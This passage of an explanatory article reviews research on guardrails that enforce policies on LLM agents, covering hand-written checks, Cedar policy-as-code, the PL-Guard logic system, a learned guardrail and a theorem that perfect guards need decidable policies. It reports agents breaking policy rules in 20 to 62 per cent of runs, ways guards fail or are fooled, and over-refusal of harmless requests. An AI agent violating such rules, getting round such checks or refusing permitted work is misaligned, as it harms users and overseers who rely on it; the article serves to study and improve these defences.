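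| Benchmark | Agent's job | Requirements | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline bookings | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

MedAgentBench had no safety policy of its own, so GPT-5.2 wrote one with 50 requirements, and an automated hazard analysis using GPT-5 added 38. Hong and colleagues warn that this policy may not reflect what hospitals would actually require. The share of enforceable requirements is 86 per cent for the other two policies, so this one lowers the average. Only two of the policies were written by people, which is a small basis for either figure. A requirement can also count as enforceable before anyone has written a check for it. The researchers could not write checks for ten of the medical requirements because they lacked the necessary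 knowledge, such as which dosage units are right for which drug.

Most of the checks are simple. For 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements, it is enough to compare fields with each other or with stored records, restrict the format of a call, ask the user for confirmation through a fixed dialogue, or send a prepared message. The other five need a program that tracks the order of calls or where information came from. One such rule blocks every other tool until the user has logged in.

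The requirements that a program could not enforce mainly concern what the agent says and how it conducts the conversation. For example, the agent should keep a neutral tone, not invent information, and ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip. Others need judgement, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks. A company can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one that a program can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". But the agent then could not compensate a customer who writes "I want my money back".

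The experiments compared agents with and without guardrails on the three benchmarks. Another language model played the user. The agents received the full policy as text in both cases.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with violations, no guardrails (%) | Tasks completed, no guardrails (%) | Tasks completed, guardrails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52 | 36 | 48 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20 | 68 | 70 |
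| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21 | 59 | 72 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23 | 59 | 67 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, users trying to cause violations | 62 | not measured | not measured |

With guardrails, there were no violations, which was guaranteed because the count includes only requirements that the guardrails enforce. An agent could still have invented information in every run. The violation rates without guardrails may be slightly too high, since a run also counted as unsafe if the agent could not supply information that the check needed.

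The guardrails did not reduce task completion. The improvements on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant, but those on τ²-Bench were not. GPT-5's gain there amounts to one task out of 50. From the records of the runs, Hong and colleagues suggest that guardrails help because a rejected call returns a message stating which requirement it broke, so the agent can try again in a permitted way. Without the guardrail, the wrong action succeeds and the task ends.

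GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may well break fewer rules. But a lower violation rate does not guarantee zero violations, and even one can be unacceptable if it leaks a patient database.

### Rules that a language model writes

Writing each check by hand takes time, and Hong and colleagues programmed only 23 for the medical policy. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a language model to write them. "Policy-as-code" means that the rules are in a file that a separate program reads and enforces. Their files use Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for deciding who may do what. In Cedar, the refund rule could look like this:

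```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 5000 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { context.confirmed };
```

The amount is in cents so that it can be a whole number. If the tool works in dollars, this rule permits a refund of 4,000 dollars.

The rules come from the following procedure:

1. A conventional program reads the definitions of the tools and lists the fields that a rule may mention, with their types.
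2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, reads this list, the agent's instructions and the written policy, and drafts the rules.
3. Cedar's own software checks the draft for errors in syntax, fields that don't exist, rules that can never apply, and rules that conflict. It sends any errors back to the model, up to three times.
4. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the policy and gives feedback for the next draft.

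At run time, Cedar evaluates each tool call outside the language model, so a customer cannot bypass a rule by persuading the model. If the checking program fails, it blocks the call. Neither property depends on the models that wrote the rules, but the correctness of the rules' meaning does, because only another model checks it.

The medical policy tells the agent to retrieve only what it needs, and the corresponding published Cedar rule forbids any request for more than 50 records. Cedar's software can confirm that the record-count field exists and contains a number, but the policy does not mention 50. According to a comment in the file, legitimate requests typically ask for ten records or fewer and should fall well below the limit, but the rule blocked 139 calls in the tests.

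Two other rules nearly contradict each other. One forbids the agent from marking an order as "stat" (immediate) unless the user has asked for urgency. The other forbids every priority except "stat". So the agent can submit a routine order only by leaving the priority blank. A standard check for contradictions can miss this, because a blank priority satisfies both rules. The second rule comes from Hong and colleagues' code, which Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 translate into Cedar.

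Cedar also has no memory of earlier calls. For the medical agent, a separate program reads the conversation and gives Cedar facts such as "the user has confirmed" or "the user has asked for urgency". It detects urgency by looking for words such as "rush" and "right away". The message "there is no rush" contains "rush", so a simple search could wrongly report urgency, and Cedar would then apply its rule correctly to false information.

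Mondl and colleagues state that their rules cover substantially more of the policy than the 23 handwritten checks, but they don't count how many of the policy's 88 requirements the rules cover. The published file contains 39 prohibitions, 19 labelled as coming from the policy and 20 from the earlier code. As evidence of wider coverage, they report that the rules block more runs. They replayed recorded runs on 300 ordinary medical tasks, none designed to provoke a violation. The Cedar rules blocked 173 of the runs, or 58 per cent, whereas the handwritten checks had found violations in 23 per cent. In most of the remaining runs, the agent only read records. Of the 84 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, the rules blocked 79.

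This is weak evidence of better coverage, since a single rule against all writing would have blocked all 84. The replay may also make the rules look stricter than they are, because the agent could not respond to a rejection by asking for the missing confirmation, and the confirmation rules blocked the most calls. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under their rules, but they warn that developers tend to switch off protection that is too restrictive.

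### Rules about facts that a language model judges

Free text has no fields for a rule to test. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model judge concept predicates, which are simple statements about the conversation, such as "the response contains actionable steps". The policy reasoning is left to a logic program written in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probabilities.

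For each request, PL-Guard works as follows:

1. The language model writes a first answer.
2. For each statement, a program asks the model whether it is true of this request and answer, and compares the scores for the next word being "True" or "False". Scores of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, give a probability of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.
3. ProbLog calculates the probability of each rule's conclusion.
4. If any form of unsafe help has a probability above 0.5, the system recommends a refusal. Otherwise, if an unnecessary refusal has a probability above 0.5, it recommends a helpful answer. If neither applies, it recommends keeping the first answer.
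5. The language model writes the final answer with this recommendation in its instructions.

In one published example, the balloon question, the model first refused to answer. It then gave a probability of 0.867 to "the response refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is harmless". ProbLog multiplied the two to get a probability of about 0.54 that the refusal was unnecessary, which was just enough to trigger a helpful answer.

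In another example, a user asked how to obtain someone else's official record. The model assigned a probability of 0.060 to "the request is harmful" and 0.107 to "the response is harmful". The probability of unsafe help was therefore 0.060 × 0.107 ≈ 0.006, and the system kept an answer that explained where to apply. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although Chatterji and colleagues point out that sending someone to the proper office is arguably safe. The logic program calculated correctly from the probabilities it received. If the answer was harmful, the model's probabilities were wrong, just as a stop-sign rule fails when the detector misses the sign.

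Multiplying the scores treats the judgements as independent. If the model gives 0.7 to both "the request is harmful" and "the response is harmful", the product is 0.49 and the system does nothing. But harmful requests and harmful responses tend to occur together, so the true probability of both could be as high as 0.7. The scores are also uncalibrated, so statements with a score of 0.7 need not be true 70 per cent of the time.

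Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 harmful ones. All the methods used Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024. Qwen3.5 judged the final answers.

| Method | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 2.0 | 22.0 | 12 |
| Policy added to the prompt | 33.2 | 0.0 | 15 |
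| Language model as judge | 5.2 | 6.0 | 33 |
| PL-Guard | 14.4 | 0.5 | 30 |

PL-Guard answered 11 fewer harmful requests than the language model as judge, but refused 23 more harmless ones. Which is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. The comparison also depends on the threshold of 0.5, which an owner could change.

PL-Guard answered fewer harmful requests when its rules were more detailed. It answered 2 per cent of them with 4 statements and 0.5 per cent with either 16 or 24. The improvement amounts to three requests, so it is only suggestive.

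PL-Guard's main advantage is that its owner can see which judgement led to a decision and change a single rule without retraining. ProbLog's calculation is exact, but a language model supplies the inputs and writes the final answer. That model may ignore the recommendation, so PL-Guard cannot guarantee anything about what the user reads.

### A guardrail that learns to apply the policy

A learned guardrail takes the policy text and the conversation as input and returns a verdict, without using a logic program. The owner can change the policy by editing its text, without retraining the guardrail or translating the policy into rules. The guardrail can also check requirements about tone or invented information, which tests on tool calls cannot cover.

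Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, first tested whether existing models apply the policy they receive. They took conversations that broke one rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict changed to "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply such policies, changed its verdict in only 36 per cent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64 per cent, or 82 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first. Reordering the rules also affected the verdicts, lowering DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 82 to 74 per cent. In a Cedar file, a deleted rule has no further effect, and the order of the rules makes no difference because any prohibition that applies blocks the call.

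LPG, a model with four billion parameters, is meant to apply policies more reliably without the delay of written reasoning. It analyses the user's intention and then the relevant rules in ten internal vectors instead of words, then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". Li and colleagues created the training examples by giving a larger model the correct verdicts and having it write the explanations. LPG learned to give the correct verdicts and to match, at certain points, the internal states of a separately described teacher model that writes out its reasoning. Most training examples varied the selection and order of the rules to discourage LPG from relying on their positions.

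On one policy benchmark, LPG gave the right verdict in 96.9 per cent of cases. The other benchmark was harder. Its examples averaged 14 rules each, and Li and colleagues shuffled the rules and added cases with the violated rule removed. LPG scored 72.2 per cent there, about the same as DynaGuard-8B's 71.8. LPG took an average of 0.75 seconds per case, compared with 8.4 for Qwen3-4B when it wrote out its reasoning.

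These accuracy figures count only whether the verdict was "safe" or "unsafe", so they don't measure how often LPG named the right rule. Nobody can read the ten vectors to find out how LPG reached a verdict. At 72 per cent accuracy, more than one verdict in four was wrong, in a task that tests the ability a guardrail with changeable rules is meant to provide.

### When a perfect guard can exist

It would be natural to hope that better training will eventually remove such errors. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that for some policies it cannot. They assume that the language model can produce every finite text. A policy is a set of forbidden texts, and a guard is a program that always returns "block" or "pass". Their theorem concerns exact guards, which block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one:

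an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

A policy is decidable if some program can determine, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. Such a program can serve as the guard.

Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. The guard may need the prompt as well as the output, so to decide whether a text w is forbidden, a program first runs the language model on each combination of prompt and random seed, one after another, until the model produces w. This search always ends because the model can produce every text. The program then runs the guard on that prompt and w to determine whether w is forbidden, so the policy is decidable.

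A guard can always check whether text contains a banned phrase, but no guard can correctly decide for every program whether it would delete the user's files. For any program P, one can write a second program that simulates P and deletes the files if and only if P finishes. A guard that judged every such program correctly would therefore determine for every P whether it finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in the 1930s.

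A guard that blocks every output is consistent with the theorem because it isn't exact. It stops all forbidden outputs, but also all permitted ones. If the policy is undecidable, any guard that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. If it wrongly blocked only a finite number, a programmer could add those as exceptions and have an exact guard, which the theorem rules out.

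A guard can be wrong about infinitely many outputs and still rarely be wrong in practice. Suppose 99 per cent of the outputs a model produces in practice come from a finite list. A guard could pass the permitted texts on that list and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden output through, and it would wrongly block at most 1 per cent of outputs. Amer and colleagues show that such a guard exists for any percentage, although no general method can construct all of these guards. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model with a maximum output length, because a finite set of forbidden texts is always decidable. A program could in principle store the complete list, but for outputs of any useful length the list would be far too long.

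The theorem therefore rules out promising a perfect guard for every policy, but it doesn't establish how often a particular guardrail fails. Even a low average failure rate can be misleading if someone is looking for failures. Suppose one use in 1,000 is an attack, attacks succeed 20 per cent of the time, and each success costs 10,000 dollars. The expected loss is then at least 0.001 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 2 dollars per use, however rarely the guardrail fails in other uses.

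Amer and colleagues also object to treating excessive blocking as the safe kind of error, because a blocked output may contain a warning or a remedy that someone needs. For example, a rule set that blocks nearly every change the medical agent tries to make to a patient's record could delay treatment.

A monitor can exactly enforce a rule about actions that it can observe and stop. It doesn't have to predict whether P will finish, because it can let the program that simulates P run and block the deletion if the program attempts it. The refund rule can also be enforced exactly, because two simple tests settle every call. Exact enforcement fails when the harm lies in the text that an action delivers. If the shop's agent can also send emails, a rule can require that the recipient is the customer, but no field shows whether the message promises a refund that the shop will never pay.
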